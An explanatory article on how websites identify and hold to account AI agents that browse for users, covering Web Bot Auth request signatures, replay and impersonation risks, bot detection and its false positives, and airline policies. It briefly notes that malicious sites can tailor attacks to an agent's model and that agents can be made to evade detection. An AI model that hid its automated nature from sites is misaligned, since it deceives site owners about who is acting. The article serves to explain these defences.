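# Identity, accountability and user intent when AI agents act on websites

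## What changes when an AI agent, not a person, uses a website?

An AI agent on the web is a program in which a large language model operates a browser. A person gives it a task in ordinary words. The program takes in the current page, the model picks a next step, and the browser carries out that step (a click, some typing, a scroll). The program then repeats the process with the changed page. Older bots mostly followed scripts that a programmer had written in advance. An agent does not need a script for each site, so it can use sites that its makers have never looked at and whose owners have built nothing for it.

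Agents can already do ordinary tasks on websites. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a mock website and tested seven agents on it, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. The agents had to book a flight, shop and post in a forum. The flight form had date pickers, drop-down menus and toggles, like a real airline's. Each agent made 1,000 attempts in total, and all seven were able to complete all three tasks, typically within three minutes.

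Suppose a woman called Mara asks an agent to book a return flight for at most €300, with no extras. The agent finds a fare of €280. The airline's page preselects travel insurance at €12, and the agent goes on to payment without clearing the box. The total of €292 is under Mara's limit, but it includes an extra she told the agent not to buy. If she had booked the flight herself, the airline could at least have said that she saw the box and left it ticked.

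### How much of the traffic comes from agents?

Cloudflare, whose network stands between visitors and more than a fifth of the web, counted 57.5% of web requests as coming from bots and 42.5% from people, a result that made headlines in 2026, according to Shrivastava, in *AI bots are reshaping the internet as human traffic loses dominance*. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a Cloudflare post by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, presents the crossing of the halfway mark as a threshold for "agent traffic". This description is loose, because the count includes all automated requests, such as those from search engines' crawlers and tools that check whether a site is up, and covers only Cloudflare's own network.

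Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026) reports that DataDome, which sells bot detection, counted nearly 25 billion "AI agent" requests from July to September. That label again includes crawlers, and two of Meta's crawlers made almost half of the requests. DataDome's narrower count, of agents that drive a browser, was 12.5 million requests in August and 58.2 million in September. A third of the September requests came from Muse, a Meta agent that became fully available only on the 22nd. The September count was still less than 1% of the monthly average for all "AI agent" requests. HUMAN Security, another vendor, found a similar proportion on its customers' sites, where agents made up 1.7% of AI-driven traffic by the end of 2025, according to TechRadar's *AI-driven traffic is the fastest-growing category of internet traffic*.

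All three companies sell tools for managing bots and so have a reason to make the numbers sound large, but their own data show that agents make up a small share of the total. Agent traffic differs from the rest in which pages it reaches. In DataDome's sample of Muse traffic, 8.9% of requests reached pages where people commit themselves to something by logging in, paying, opening an account, filling a cart or submitting a form.

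### What passes between a browser and a website

When Mara opens the airline's page, her browser sends an HTTP request. This is a short block of text with a method (GET to fetch something, POST to submit something), the path of the page, and a number of labelled lines, the headers. The server sends the page back. A request from her laptop might start like this:

```
GET /flights/return HTTP/1.1
Host: airline.example
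User-Agent: Mozilla/5.0 (Windows NT 10.0; Win64; x64) Chrome/140.0.0.0
Cookie: session=8f2c61d09ab7
```

Nothing in these lines requires a person. Any program can send them.

The User-Agent header is the sender's description of itself, usually the name and version of a browser and the operating system it runs on. The server has no way to check this description. Nottingham (2026) calls such headers "trivially spoofed" in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

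A cookie keeps Mara logged in as she uses a site. HTTP treats every request as new, so the site needs a way to connect her later clicks to her login. The server checks her password once, opens a session (a record that this visitor is Mara) and sends her browser a cookie containing a long random string. Her browser attaches the string to every later request, and the server looks it up to identify her. The server can't tell whether Mara or someone else with the same string sent the request.

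A public-key signature instead uses two linked numbers, a private key that its owner keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. The owner's computer combines a message with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the message, the signature and the public key can then calculate whether the signature was made from exactly that message with the matching private key. If someone alters even one character on the way, the check fails. The check does not establish that the message is true or who holds the private key. Identifying the holder requires a trustworthy place to look up the public key.

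### The parties, and what reaches the site

Mara is the principal, meaning the person or organisation the agent acts for. The operator is the company or person that runs the agent service and sends its requests. The interaction also involves the developer of the model that chooses the clicks, the browser and its maker, and the website, in this case the airline's.

One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI trained the model behind ChatGPT's agent and also runs the agent. With Claude for Chrome, Anthropic supplies the model and the extension, and Google supplies the browser. In *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a university research group ran three open-source agent programs, written by other people, on a model trained by OpenAI. When something goes wrong, "the AI company" may therefore be two or three companies, or a customer running the agent on a laptop.

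Site owners can record a lot about each visit. The test site that Kang and colleagues built stored each visitor's network address, the timing and headers of each request and the settings of the encrypted connection, while a script in the page recorded clicks, typing, scrolling and mouse movements. How much of this data reveals that a visitor is an agent depends heavily on where the agent runs. A cloud agent visits sites from its operator's servers. An in-browser agent acts inside the user's own browser, usually with the user's logged-in session. Site owners already know how to handle crawlers, an older kind of automated visitor that collects pages in bulk for search engines or for training models.

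| | Crawler | Cloud agent | In-browser agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a visit | The operator's schedule | A user's request | A user's request |
| Network address | A data centre, often on a published list | A data centre, sometimes on a published list | The user's home or office |
| User-Agent | Usually the crawler's own name | A name of its own or an ordinary browser's | An ordinary browser's |
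| Session cookie | Usually none | Only if the user has logged in through the remote browser | The user's own |

A well-behaved crawler is easy to recognise. OpenAI's search crawler puts the name OAI-SearchBot and a link in its User-Agent header, and OpenAI publishes the IP addresses it uses. Cloud agents vary in how they identify themselves. Google labels its own Google-Agent and publishes the IP addresses, but treats it as a user's tool. Such tools generally ignore robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner sets rules for bots, because a user asked for the visit. When the programmer Simon Willison looked at a request from ChatGPT's agent in August 2025, its User-Agent was that of an ordinary Chrome browser. Only another header, which gave ChatGPT's web address and was accompanied by a signature, showed where the request came from. Both are declared agents, meaning that their requests say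 they are automated and name a service, but a site owner who reads only the User-Agent would not recognise OpenAI's.

An in-browser agent gives a website much less evidence of its presence. Its requests come from Mara's own connection, and the details a page can request from the browser, such as screen size and installed fonts, describe her own machine. Wang and colleagues found that three different agents running on the same Mac produced identical details. Their human volunteers used their own computers, so the study could not measure how often an agent and its owner would look the same. Wang and colleagues warn against concluding from the lack of overlap in their data that agents and people would not overlap in practice.

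Agents also differ in how they read a page, so two agents given the same task on the same page may see different content. No request header reveals which method an agent uses. Kang and colleagues distinguish agents that read screenshots, the page's underlying code, or the accessibility tree, which is a simplified outline of buttons, labels and fields like the one screen readers use. An agent working from screenshots may not see an insurance box further down the page until it scrolls there, while one working from the code may receive the box from the start, along with text that the page hides from human visitors.

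### Five questions that a login used to answer together

An airline that receives a booking might want to know:

- Is this software?
- Whose software is it?
- For whom does it act?
- What may it do?
- Is this what the person wanted?

For about thirty years, websites could more or less rely on a password to support several assumptions at once. When someone logged in as Mara and clicked "Pay", the airline assumed that a person was there, using her own browser, that the person was Mara, that she could do whatever her account allowed, and that she meant to do it. None of this was certain, since families share passwords, thieves steal them, and people click without reading. But the assumptions were usually all correct, so a site could treat them as one.

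Many sites can still ignore most of the questions on the list. Nottingham points out that the owner of a struggling server only needs to find the clients that send too many requests, whoever or whatever they are. An owner who wants to measure human readership only has to separate people from software. An owner who admits only approved bots needs to know each bot's name. Selling a flight to someone's agent raises every question on the list, and answering one does not answer the next.

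A visitor from a cloud or content-delivery address is probably a program. In DataDome's sample, 99.3% of Muse's requests came from such infrastructure. But many customers rent machines from the same cloud companies, so an airline can't rely on the address to distinguish Mara's agent from a ticket tout's script. Nottingham describes bots being penalised for what other users of their address have done. Nottingham also thinks "bot vs. human" is probably an unhelpful way to divide visitors, since a bot may act for one user, a group, a company or several of these at once.

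A signature on a request can show whose software sent it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains how a site can confirm that a request came from ChatGPT. The signature does not show which ChatGPT user is behind the request, so a fraudster who signs up for the service sends requests that pass the same check as Mara's. The charter of the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* group, which is standardising such signatures, puts authentication of the end user (checking that they are who they claim to be) out of scope. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* classes the agent as an "intermediary", a bot that end users can control, rather than one that its operator controls directly.

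Even the name of the service doesn't establish exactly what is running. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) distinguish the trained model, the agent (that model with its instructions and tools), the particular running copy, and the authority that a person or organisation has granted to it. A site can know which company is behind the service without knowing any of these four things.

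If the agent runs inside Mara's browser, its requests carry her session cookie. The airline can tell that the requests belong to Mara's account, but not that she allowed only one booking under €300, because the cookie gives access to the entire account. The agent could also use her air miles or cancel a trip she booked last month, and each request would look like hers. Businesses have the same problem with their internal agents. Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure of 21.9% for organisations that give agents their own identity; the others run them on shared keys or staff credentials.

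Suppose, finally, that the airline had proof of the service's identity, proof that the service acts for Mara, and a reliable statement that it may spend up to €300 on a return flight. The €292 booking would pass every check, but Mara would still have insurance that she had told the agent not to buy. Her instruction about extras never reached the airline. Otsuka and colleagues make the related point that using credentials to verify what an agent is does not guarantee what it will do.

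Adding "no extras" to the permission would rule out the insurance, but only if somebody thought of it beforehand and the airline's system could tell an extra from a fare. It would not rule out a departure at five in the morning or an airport ninety kilometres from the city Mara had in mind. She hadn't excluded either, but she might have refused both if asked.

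## How can an agent prove which service sent it?

An airline that wants to know whose software is making a booking can check the User-Agent header, the network address, or a secret agreed with the operator in advance. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the problems with all three. It specifies Web Bot Auth, a method for automated clients to sign their web requests. The text, dated 1 September 2026, is the first version of Web Bot Auth that the responsible IETF working group has adopted as its own draft.

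The User-Agent header is easy to forge, and it works poorly even for agents that identify themselves honestly. Many agents control Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome is built on. Some sites send different page code to different browsers, so an agent may need to identify itself as Chromium to make sure that pages render. It may also need to show the site that it isn't a person using Chromium, and a single header serves both purposes badly.

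An IP address is weak proof of which service sent an agent, because the service may not own the address. Suppose a start-up runs its agent on machines rented from a cloud company. The cloud company publishes the machines' addresses as its own, and the start-up publishes some of the same addresses as its agent's. Very little connects the start-up's list to whoever is renting those machines today. The start-up could buy its own block of addresses, but blocks are expensive, take specialist knowledge to set up, and may have a bad reputation from an earlier owner.

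A shared secret, such as a long random key that the agent attaches to every request, works well enough between an operator and a few partner sites. But an operator whose agent might visit any site would have to make an arrangement with every one of them. Each site could leak the secret, and the operator could not change it without telling them all.

Meunier and Major wanted a method that works between a site and an agent's operator who have never dealt with each other. Public-key signatures meet this need because the operator can publish a public key, and every site can use that same key to check its signatures.

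### From the key directory to the server's check

Web Bot Auth builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a general standard for signing parts of a web message, which the IETF published as RFC 9421 in February 2024. Web Bot Auth settles some choices that the general standard leaves open, including which parts a bot must sign and where a site can find the key.

The operator first generates a pair of keys. It puts the public key in a key directory, a small file that anyone can download from a fixed path on the operator's domain. Each entry in the directory holds a key, a fingerprint calculated from the key, and usually the dates between which the key is valid. The key in the draft's sample directory is valid for 30 days.

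The agent then attaches three headers to each request. A request from Mara's cloud agent to the airline might look like this, with the times from the draft's own example and the long header split over several lines:

```
GET /flights/return HTTP/1.1
Host: airline.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig");
    keyid="ba3e64==";created=1700000000;
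    expires=1700011111;tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:abc=:
```

Signature-Agent gives the domain where the airline can find the operator's key directory. The brackets in Signature-Input contain the covered components, which are the parts of the request that the signature protects. Here they are the name of the site (`@authority`) and the Signature-Agent value. Signature-Input also includes the signature's start and end times, in seconds since the beginning of 1970, and the key's fingerprint. The Signature header holds the signature itself, which is much longer in practice.

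To make the signature, the agent writes out the covered components and the terms as lines of text in a prescribed form. This text is the signature base:

```
"@authority": airline.example
"signature-agent";key="sig": "https://agent.example"
"@signature-params": ("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig");
    keyid="ba3e64==";created=1700000000;
    expires=1700011111;tag="web-bot-auth"
```

The agent signs these lines with its private key. It doesn't need to send them, because the airline can write out the same lines from the request it received. The check fails if a covered part has changed on the way, but it doesn't detect changes to the rest of the request.

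The airline's server goes through four steps:

1. It reads the three headers. If it can't make sense of them, it may answer with an error.
2. It looks in its own store for a key with this fingerprint that came from the URL in Signature-Agent.
3. If it has no such key, it downloads the operator's directory and looks there.
4. It rebuilds the signature base, then checks the signature and the dates.

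The server should keep its copy of the directory for as long as the operator's caching instructions allow, so most requests need no download.

Meunier and Major distinguish three outcomes. A request is *verified* if the key and the signature check out. It is *invalid* if the signature, the covered components, the key or the dates fail a check. It is *unverified* if the server cannot get enough information to decide, for instance because the operator's directory is down. If the airline treated unverified requests as invalid, one broken directory would shut out all of that operator's users. If it treated them as verified, an impostor could get through by naming a directory that never answers. The draft recommends leaving unverified requests to the site's existing bot checks. It recommends the same for unsigned requests, which give the server no evidence about the sender.

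### Why the URL and the key belong together

If a server stored keys by fingerprint alone and ignored the URL, an attacker could impersonate another service. Suppose Victor publishes his own key at fraud.example. He sends the airline a properly signed request with fraud.example in the Signature-Agent header, and the airline's server downloads and stores his key. He then sends another request, signed with the same key, but puts ChatGPT's domain in the header. The server finds the stored key by its fingerprint, verifies the signature, and logs the visit as ChatGPT's.

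OpenAI would not notice this and could not stop it, even by changing or withdrawing its keys, because the airline's server never contacts OpenAI's directory.

The draft therefore requires servers to look up the URL and key together. The airline's server has an entry for Victor's key at fraud.example but none at ChatGPT's domain, so it downloads OpenAI's directory. The key isn't there, so the server does not attribute the request to ChatGPT.

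Victor might also try copying OpenAI's public key into his own directory. Jonathan Hoyland pointed out at the working group's November 2025 meeting in Montréal that anyone can host anyone's public key, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025). The copy gains Victor little under the September draft. He can't sign anything new without OpenAI's private key, and he can't pass off one of OpenAI's old requests as his own, because every signature now has to cover the Signature-Agent value. The draft also recommends that a directory's server sign its response with each key on the list. A site that checks these signatures can tell whether the key holders put the list together or somebody copied it.

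### Copied signatures and withdrawn keys

The signature in the example lasts for 11,111 seconds, or about 3 hours and 5 minutes. It covers the airline's name but not the method, path or body of the request. In what engineers call a replay, anyone who gets the three headers in that time can attach them to a different request to the airline, such as a POST to the payment page with contents they choose, and the signature will still be valid when the airline's server checks it.

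Encryption hides the headers from an eavesdropper on the network, but a proxy that decrypts the traffic can see them, and a carelessly configured log may keep them. A stranger who copied them could pass off a request as one from the operator of Mara's agent. The copied headers would not work at another airline, because its name is different, and they would not log anyone in as Mara, because that requires her cookie.

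An agent can limit the damage by covering more of the request.

| What the signature covers | What a copy can still be used for at that site |
|---|---|
| The site's name | Any method, page and body |
| The site's name, the method and the path | The same method and page, with any search terms in the address and any body |
| The full address and the method | The same method and address, with any body |
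| The full address, the method and a digest of the body | The same request again |

The request that Willison recorded from ChatGPT's agent in August 2025 matches the table's second row, and its signature was valid for one hour. Cloudflare recommends that the signature cover at least the site's name, which is also the draft's minimum. If the signature covers the full address, an intermediary that reorders the search terms in the address will break the signature.

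In Mara's booking, the body contains the passenger's name, the fare and the insurance choice. To protect it, the agent has to add a digest (a short value calculated from the body) and sign that. Meunier and Major decided not to make this compulsory. Most automated traffic only fetches pages, and a compulsory digest would force every agent to hold a complete body in memory before sending it. This is sensible for crawlers, but it means that a valid signature on a purchase may not show what the agent ordered. The airline can refuse the request and ask for a signature that covers more, but it doesn't have to.

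A site can also require a nonce, a random single-use value, and refuse any value it has seen before. ChatGPT's signature contained one. This works only if all of the site's servers share one record of used values, which the draft also leaves to each site. The draft recommends that signatures last no longer than 24 hours.

A stolen private key is worse than a copied signature, because the thief can sign new requests. The operator's only remedy is to remove the public key from its directory and publish a replacement. The removal doesn't reach a site until it next downloads the directory, and the draft's sample directory allows sites to keep a copy for one day (86,400 seconds). If the airline downloads the directory at nine on Monday morning and the operator removes the key five minutes later, the airline's server can keep accepting the thief's signatures until nine on Tuesday morning.

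The draft has no faster way to revoke a key. Meunier and Major describe short signature lifetimes as the only measure that acts sooner, but these help only against copied signatures, because a thief with the private key can keep producing new ones. An operator can reduce the delay by telling sites to keep the directory for an hour instead of a day, though sites then have to download it more often.

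The delay could also exceed a day. A server must not discard its stored keys just because a download failed, or every outage at an operator would revoke that operator's keys everywhere. If the directory is unreachable when the airline's copy expires, the airline may keep accepting the withdrawn key until the directory comes back.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that a holder of a key published at a certain URL signed the covered parts of the message. Meunier and Major state that the signature does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether the request is authorised.

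A valid signature links an agent to a URL but does not show who operates that URL. A fraudster can register a respectable-sounding domain, publish a key there and send valid signatures, all within a day. When sites start to block the domain, he can register another, and the draft does not try to prevent this. Signatures do let the airline tell that today's visitor comes from the same URL as one that behaved well last month, and it can limit or block that URL much as it now does with an IP address. The airline needs information from elsewhere to identify a company it could complain to or sue.

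A signature from a well-known operator doesn't show that the agent is acting properly, since the agent may have misread the page or be working for a dishonest user. The signature also doesn't contain Mara's €300 limit or her instruction about extras, and it isn't meant to identify her. The draft warns that sites could use a key tied to one person to track them, and it favors keys that represent a company or a product. Payment protocols that reuse request signatures need separate records of what the buyer approved.

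Sometimes two services handle the same request. In the draft's example, a user's agent fetches a page through a remote browser on another domain. The agent signs the method, the site's name, the path and its own Signature-Agent entry. The browser then signs the same method, name and path, along with its own entry and everything the agent put into the three headers. The site can check each signature separately against the key of the service that made it.

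The signatures show the site only that the browser forwarded a request with the agent's signature on it, not that Alice's agent had engaged the browser to act for it. The browser's signature covers the agent's, but the agent's signature contains nothing about the browser, so a dishonest browser service that obtained the agent's signed headers could add its own signature and produce exactly the same request.

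Delegation gives a party limited authority while keeping it visible as a separate party. To show it here, the agent would have to sign a statement naming the browser and what the browser was allowed to do. That statement would still not show that Alice had approved the agent. Meunier and Major leave delegation to a separate specification. Their example also lacks the expiry time that the draft requires for every signature, so developers should not copy it unchanged.

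### An unfinished standard

The working group has a narrow task. According to the charter on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, it is to standardise ways for crawlers, web archivers, link checkers and AI agents to authenticate themselves to sites that mainly serve people. Besides the authentication of end users, the charter rules out:

- interfaces meant for software, including those between agents
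- tracking or assigning reputation to bots
- a vocabulary for what bots intend to do
- techniques for telling bots that do not take part from people

The last exclusion means that the standard can only ever help with bots whose operators want to be recognised.

The group is behind schedule. The IETF formed it on 23 October 2025 and gave it until 30 April 2026 to send two specifications to the steering group that approves internet standards. One was to cover authentication and the other a way to convey more information about a bot. Operational guidance was due by 31 August. The group adopted Meunier and Major's text as its authentication draft on 1 September and, according to the draft's status page, has not yet sent it to the steering group. The draft expires on 5 March 2027 unless a newer version replaces it, so developers who implement it now should expect changes.

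Part of the delay comes from disagreement about whether the group has the right goal. At the first session, in July 2025, speakers from Cloudflare, the BBC, Google and OpenAI explained why they wanted signatures, according to *webbotauth* (2025), a summary of the discussion. At the Montréal meeting, less than two weeks after the group was formed, several experienced participants asked it to go back and define the problem. The chairs dropped the planned presentations of detailed proposals. At the end, David Schinazi, one of the chairs, acknowledged that many in the room disagreed with the charter.

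Two of the objections recorded by the IETF bear directly on agents. Daniel Gillmor described a consumer organisation whose bot checks what prices an anonymous shopper would see. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can show it different prices. He also expected sites and unidentified bots to keep fighting each other whatever the group did, so signatures would mainly create a "fast lane for well-resourced providers". Alissa Cooper asked whether anyone really cares about a bot's identity, or only uses it as a poor substitute for knowing how the bot behaves. Nottingham replied that identity has some useful properties but also risks centralisation, because bots would build reputations over time.

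Cooper's point is right when a site first encounters an operator, because the site can't predict from the name how the agent will behave. The point is weaker after a thousand visits, because the site can then link its own observations to a name that others can't easily forge. But this also favours operators that already have a record, which is the risk Nottingham saw and close to what Gillmor feared. The September draft makes signing voluntary and gives sites no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently, though they can still do so. Meanwhile, the agenda for the group's July 2026 meeting (IETF, 2026) allots 40 minutes to signatures and another 40 to an alternative, a proposal for anonymous bot authentication.

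*Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a card that each operator publishes about its own agent. The card can give a name, a contact address, the location of the keys, the expected User-Agent, the name that identifies the agent in robots.txt and the number of requests a site should expect. It can also indicate whether a user's request or the operator's schedule starts each visit. A registry, in this proposal, is a list of URLs that lead to such cards, and anyone could keep one in a public code repository.

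Operators fill in the cards themselves, and the June 2026 version of the proposal has no procedure for checking what they write. Guerreiro and colleagues warn that malicious actors may enter properties that are not theirs, and they tell sites to verify the signatures on signed cards. Much of the proposal is still unwritten, including the main privacy considerations and the format for request rates. The card also has no field for the registered company behind an agent. It could give the airline an email address, but the airline would still have to find out which company is responsible for the booking.

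### Who signs and who checks

Several large operators have started signing requests before the standard is finished. OpenAI signs the requests of ChatGPT Work's cloud browser. Its documentation gives the Signature-Agent value as a bare address, the form used in earlier drafts. The September draft requires signers to put a label before the address, like the `sig=` in Mara's example, and lets servers choose whether to accept the old form. A server that accepts only the new form would fail to recognise ChatGPT.

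Google published its instructions for site owners on 4 May 2026, according to its *Changelog*. In *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, Google explains that only some requests from Google-Agent carry signatures, and advises sites to keep checking addresses and User-Agents as well. For now, this limits how well the signatures protect against impostors, because an unsigned request in Google-Agent's name may be genuine and a site cannot reject it just because the signature is missing.

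Google also suggests that when speed matters, a site can respond first, check the signature afterwards, and penalise the sender's later requests if the check fails. That is reasonable for an article or a search page, but an airline that did this on its payment page would sell the ticket before it knew whose agent was buying.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers signing in AgentCore Browser, its remote browser for agent developers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now reduces CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth (Preview)* (2025) presents signing mainly as a way to encounter fewer CAPTCHAs, the puzzles sites use to keep bots out. However, AWS's documentation, *Reducing CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth*, warns that site owners may block, monitor or slow down an agent's traffic even if it is signed. Smaller services have joined Cloudflare's programme for signed agents. Cloudflare's *The age of agents*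 quotes supporters from Browserbase and Anchor Browser, which provide browsers for agents, and from Block, the company behind the agent Goose.

Most site owners will never check the signatures themselves, because the companies that handle traffic between visitors and websites do it for them and can pass on the result. OpenAI says Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel verify its signatures automatically, and AWS names Akamai, Cloudflare and HUMAN for its own browser. A site that runs its own check has to make sure that no proxy in front of it removes the three headers or rewrites a signed part of the request.

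Even after verifying an agent, a site may still need to allow its traffic. OpenAI explains how site owners using Akamai, Cloudflare or HUMAN can set a rule that allows ChatGPT's traffic, while sites on Vercel need no extra setting. OpenAI encourages HUMAN's customers to allow that traffic through sign-in and checkout, the pages where a mistaken or fraudulent request does the most harm.

Cloudflare also keeps a list of approved bots. Operators apply to join it, and if Cloudflare rejects them, its dashboard doesn't show the reason. Cloudflare removes services from its global allowlist if they break its requirements. Any operator can publish a key without permission, but how much that helps depends a good deal on lists like this one. This partly supports Gillmor's worry about a fast lane. However, sites relied on lists of approved bots before signatures existed, and those lists identified bots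 by addresses and names that were easier to fake or confuse.

OpenAI, Google and AWS all sign requests from browsers that run on servers, where users can't reach the private key. An agent in Mara's own browser is a harder case. If the operator put its private key in the browser extension, any user who took the extension apart could copy the key and sign as the operator. If each installation had its own key, each key would identify one person, and the directory would hold an enormous number of keys, even though the draft tells servers to limit how many they accept. The operator's server could instead sign each request for the extension, but a user who altered the extension could then get signatures for requests the agent never made.

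## What can a website do when an agent does not identify itself?

An agent in Mara's own browser may have no safe way to sign its requests, and an operator that could sign may choose not to. According to Meunier and Major, the airline learns nothing about the sender from an unsigned request. The sender may be a person, a program whose maker has never heard of Web Bot Auth, or a program that somebody is trying to hide.

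A missing signature makes it slightly more likely that a visitor is a person. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 visits come from agents, and half of those visits are signed. Agents then account for 1,000 of the 99,000 unsigned visits, or about 1%, compared with 2% of all visits. But a missing signature is not a sign of bad faith, and Meunier and Major are right to warn site owners against treating it as one.

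The draft lets a site refuse an unsigned request and ask for a signature. Ordinary browsers can't supply one, so an airline that required one on every page would turn away its human customers.

### What an operator gains and loses by signing

A site that recognises an agent can let it in, allow it more requests or spare it the CAPTCHAs. It can also block the agent more easily. Amazon has blocked Meta's agent Muse while Walmart has partnered with it, according to The Indian Express' *United Airlines moves to block AI agents from its platform*. An operator in that position would want to sign its agent's requests to Walmart but not those to Amazon, and it could do so because each request is signed separately.

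A website may also show a recognised agent a different page. Meunier and Major list "providing different content to bots" among the uses of their identifier, and that content could include fares. Suppose the airline offers Mara €280 when she visits in person, but offers €295 to declared agents because their searches cost it money and rarely end in a sale. Her agent would book at €295, which is under her limit, and she would have no reason to suspect that a lower fare existed. Gillmor raised the same worry about price-checking bots. The airline might instead offer agents a discount to win their business, but the operator can't know in advance which it will do.

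Recognizing agents also carries a security risk. *A Whole New World* (2025), a paper on attacks against agents, warns that if a malicious site works out which model is behind an agent, it can tailor its attack to that model's known weaknesses.

How much an operator gains by not identifying its agent depends on where the agent runs. Search Engine Journal's *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open* points out that Muse publishes no User-Agent name that a site's robots.txt file could mention. But nearly all of the Muse traffic in DataDome's sample came from cloud infrastructure, so the missing name doesn't hide much. An agent that uses Mara's own connection and browser hides far more by not identifying itself. Operators therefore have the least incentive to identify the agents that sites have most trouble recognising by other means.

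### What can give an undeclared agent away

A site can start looking for undeclared agents by checking the visitor's network address and how the visitor opens the encrypted connection. Browsers and programming tools open it in slightly different ways, and a JA4 fingerprint is a short code that summarises these differences. A simple script that identifies itself as Chrome may open the connection in a way that Chrome never would. An agent that drives a real copy of Chrome opens it as Chrome does, so this check won't expose it.

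Scripts in the page can then examine the browser. *A Whole New World* lists two useful kinds of trace. Many agents control the browser through automation libraries such as Selenium, Puppeteer or Playwright, which can leave signs of their presence. Other agents work through a browser extension, which the page may be able to detect by probing for the extension's ID or for files that it loads. Detecting the extension doesn't prove that the agent is acting, though, because Mara may have it installed and still book this particular flight by hand.

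A visitor's behaviour can also help a website recognise an agent. An agent may fill in a whole form at once or move the pointer in ways that people don't. It may also pause after each change to the page while the model picks the next step. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) looks for such patterns in how agents interact with a page's interface.

Finally, the site can set a challenge, such as a CAPTCHA. If Mara's agent gets stuck, it can ask her to solve the challenge and then carry on, so a solved challenge would show at most that a person was present at that moment.

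Most of these signals fail for an agent in a logged-in browser, because the connection, the machine and the session are all Mara's. The site can then use only traces of the extension and behaviour. Even the behaviour may be mixed, since Mara could type in the passenger details herself and leave the choice of flight to the agent. In that case, it isn't clear whether the session counts as an agent's.

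Two studies from June 2026 combine several kinds of signal. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) used honeysites, websites set up to record automated visitors. The researchers wrote scripts for Selenium, Puppeteer, Playwright and two newer tools, Crawl4AI and BrowserUse, each in an ordinary and a "stealth" version. They also collected JA4 fingerprints. Because they ran the tools themselves, they knew which tool had made each of those visits and could match the traces to it.

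Kang and colleagues used their test site's records to work out which of several agents had made a visit, a harder task than separating bots from people. An airline could use this method to tell agent programs apart even if they didn't identify themselves, but it still wouldn't learn whom an agent was working for.

Results like these don't carry over easily to a real airline. A laboratory can measure how often it recognises the tools it ran, but the airline will also meet agents that nobody tested. Developers can also change their agents to look more like people, so a detection rate may not hold for long. Above all, the airline needs to know how often a detector would flag its own customers. That depends on who they are and what software they use, and the volunteers in Wang and colleagues' study can't represent all of them.

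### Most of the flagged visitors may be people

Suppose the airline has 100,000 sessions in a day and agents make up 2% of them. Its detector catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 3% of the people. These numbers are invented, but many site owners would be happy to buy a detector this accurate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| People | 2,940 | 95,060 | 98,000 |
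| Total | 4,740 | 95,260 | 100,000 |

The detector wrongly flags 3% of people, but there are 49 people for every agent, so only 38% of the flagged sessions belong to agents. For nine out of ten flags to be right, the airline would have to cut that 3% to about 0.2% without missing any more agents.

The share of agents may be much smaller than 2%. Uber handled 320 million trips and deliveries in the week of Halloween 2026, and agents placed 500 of the food orders and booked four of the rides, according to Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*. That is about one in 635,000. If Uber had run the hypothetical detector on that week's orders, it would have caught roughly 450 agents and flagged 9.6 million trips and deliveries that people had ordered. Uber can only have counted the agents it recognised, so the true number may be higher, but it would have to be thousands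 of times higher before most of the flagged orders came from agents.

The harm to a person wrongly flagged as a bot depends on how the site responds. An extra question takes them a few seconds to answer, but a block stops them from booking the flight. The airline may never find out about the mistake, because blocked customers look like blocked bots in its records. Kang and colleagues mention that some sites serve misleading content to the bots they detect. A person flagged by mistake on such a site could end up comparing fares that don't exist.

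Detectors also wrongly flag some people far more often than others. A screen reader user may complete a whole booking by keyboard without moving the pointer. Voice-control software can produce clicks with no hand movement before them, and password managers fill in forms instantly. United Airlines advertises that its site works by keyboard and with screen readers such as JAWS and VoiceOver. A customer who uses the site this way could look a lot like an agent to a detector that relies on pointer movement.

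An average error rate can hide a much higher rate among people who use assistive software. Suppose 1,000 of the airline's 98,000 human visitors use such software and the detector flags 300 of them. If it also flags 2,640 of the other 97,000, the overall error rate is 3%, but the rate is 30% for the first group and 2.7% for everyone else. The detector would probably flag the same customers every time they came back. A site owner who buys a detector should ask for its error rate among users of assistive software and test the detector with some of those users.

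Even a correct flag may lead to a bad decision. Many of the 1,800 agents in the example could be working for paying customers. Biometric Update's *Indicio* reports on a webinar whose speakers described a traveller called Sarah, whose household assistant redeems 120,000 of her air miles one night without her permission. Somebody may have hijacked her account, or her husband may have asked about a flight. If the airline blocks all agents, it shuts out both the hijacker and Sarah. Indicio sells identity credentials for agents, so it has an interest in making blocking look crude, but it is right on this point. A detector can show that software is probably acting, but not whether Sarah wanted it to.

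### United's ban and Delta's conditions

United Airlines announced on 11 November 2026 that it was restricting "unauthorized, third-party personal AI agents or assistants", as quoted in CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*. The restriction covers United's own platforms and bookings through travel agencies. According to Search Engine Journal, United says in its FAQ that it doesn't yet work with any third-party agents, so none are authorized and the policy currently bans them all.

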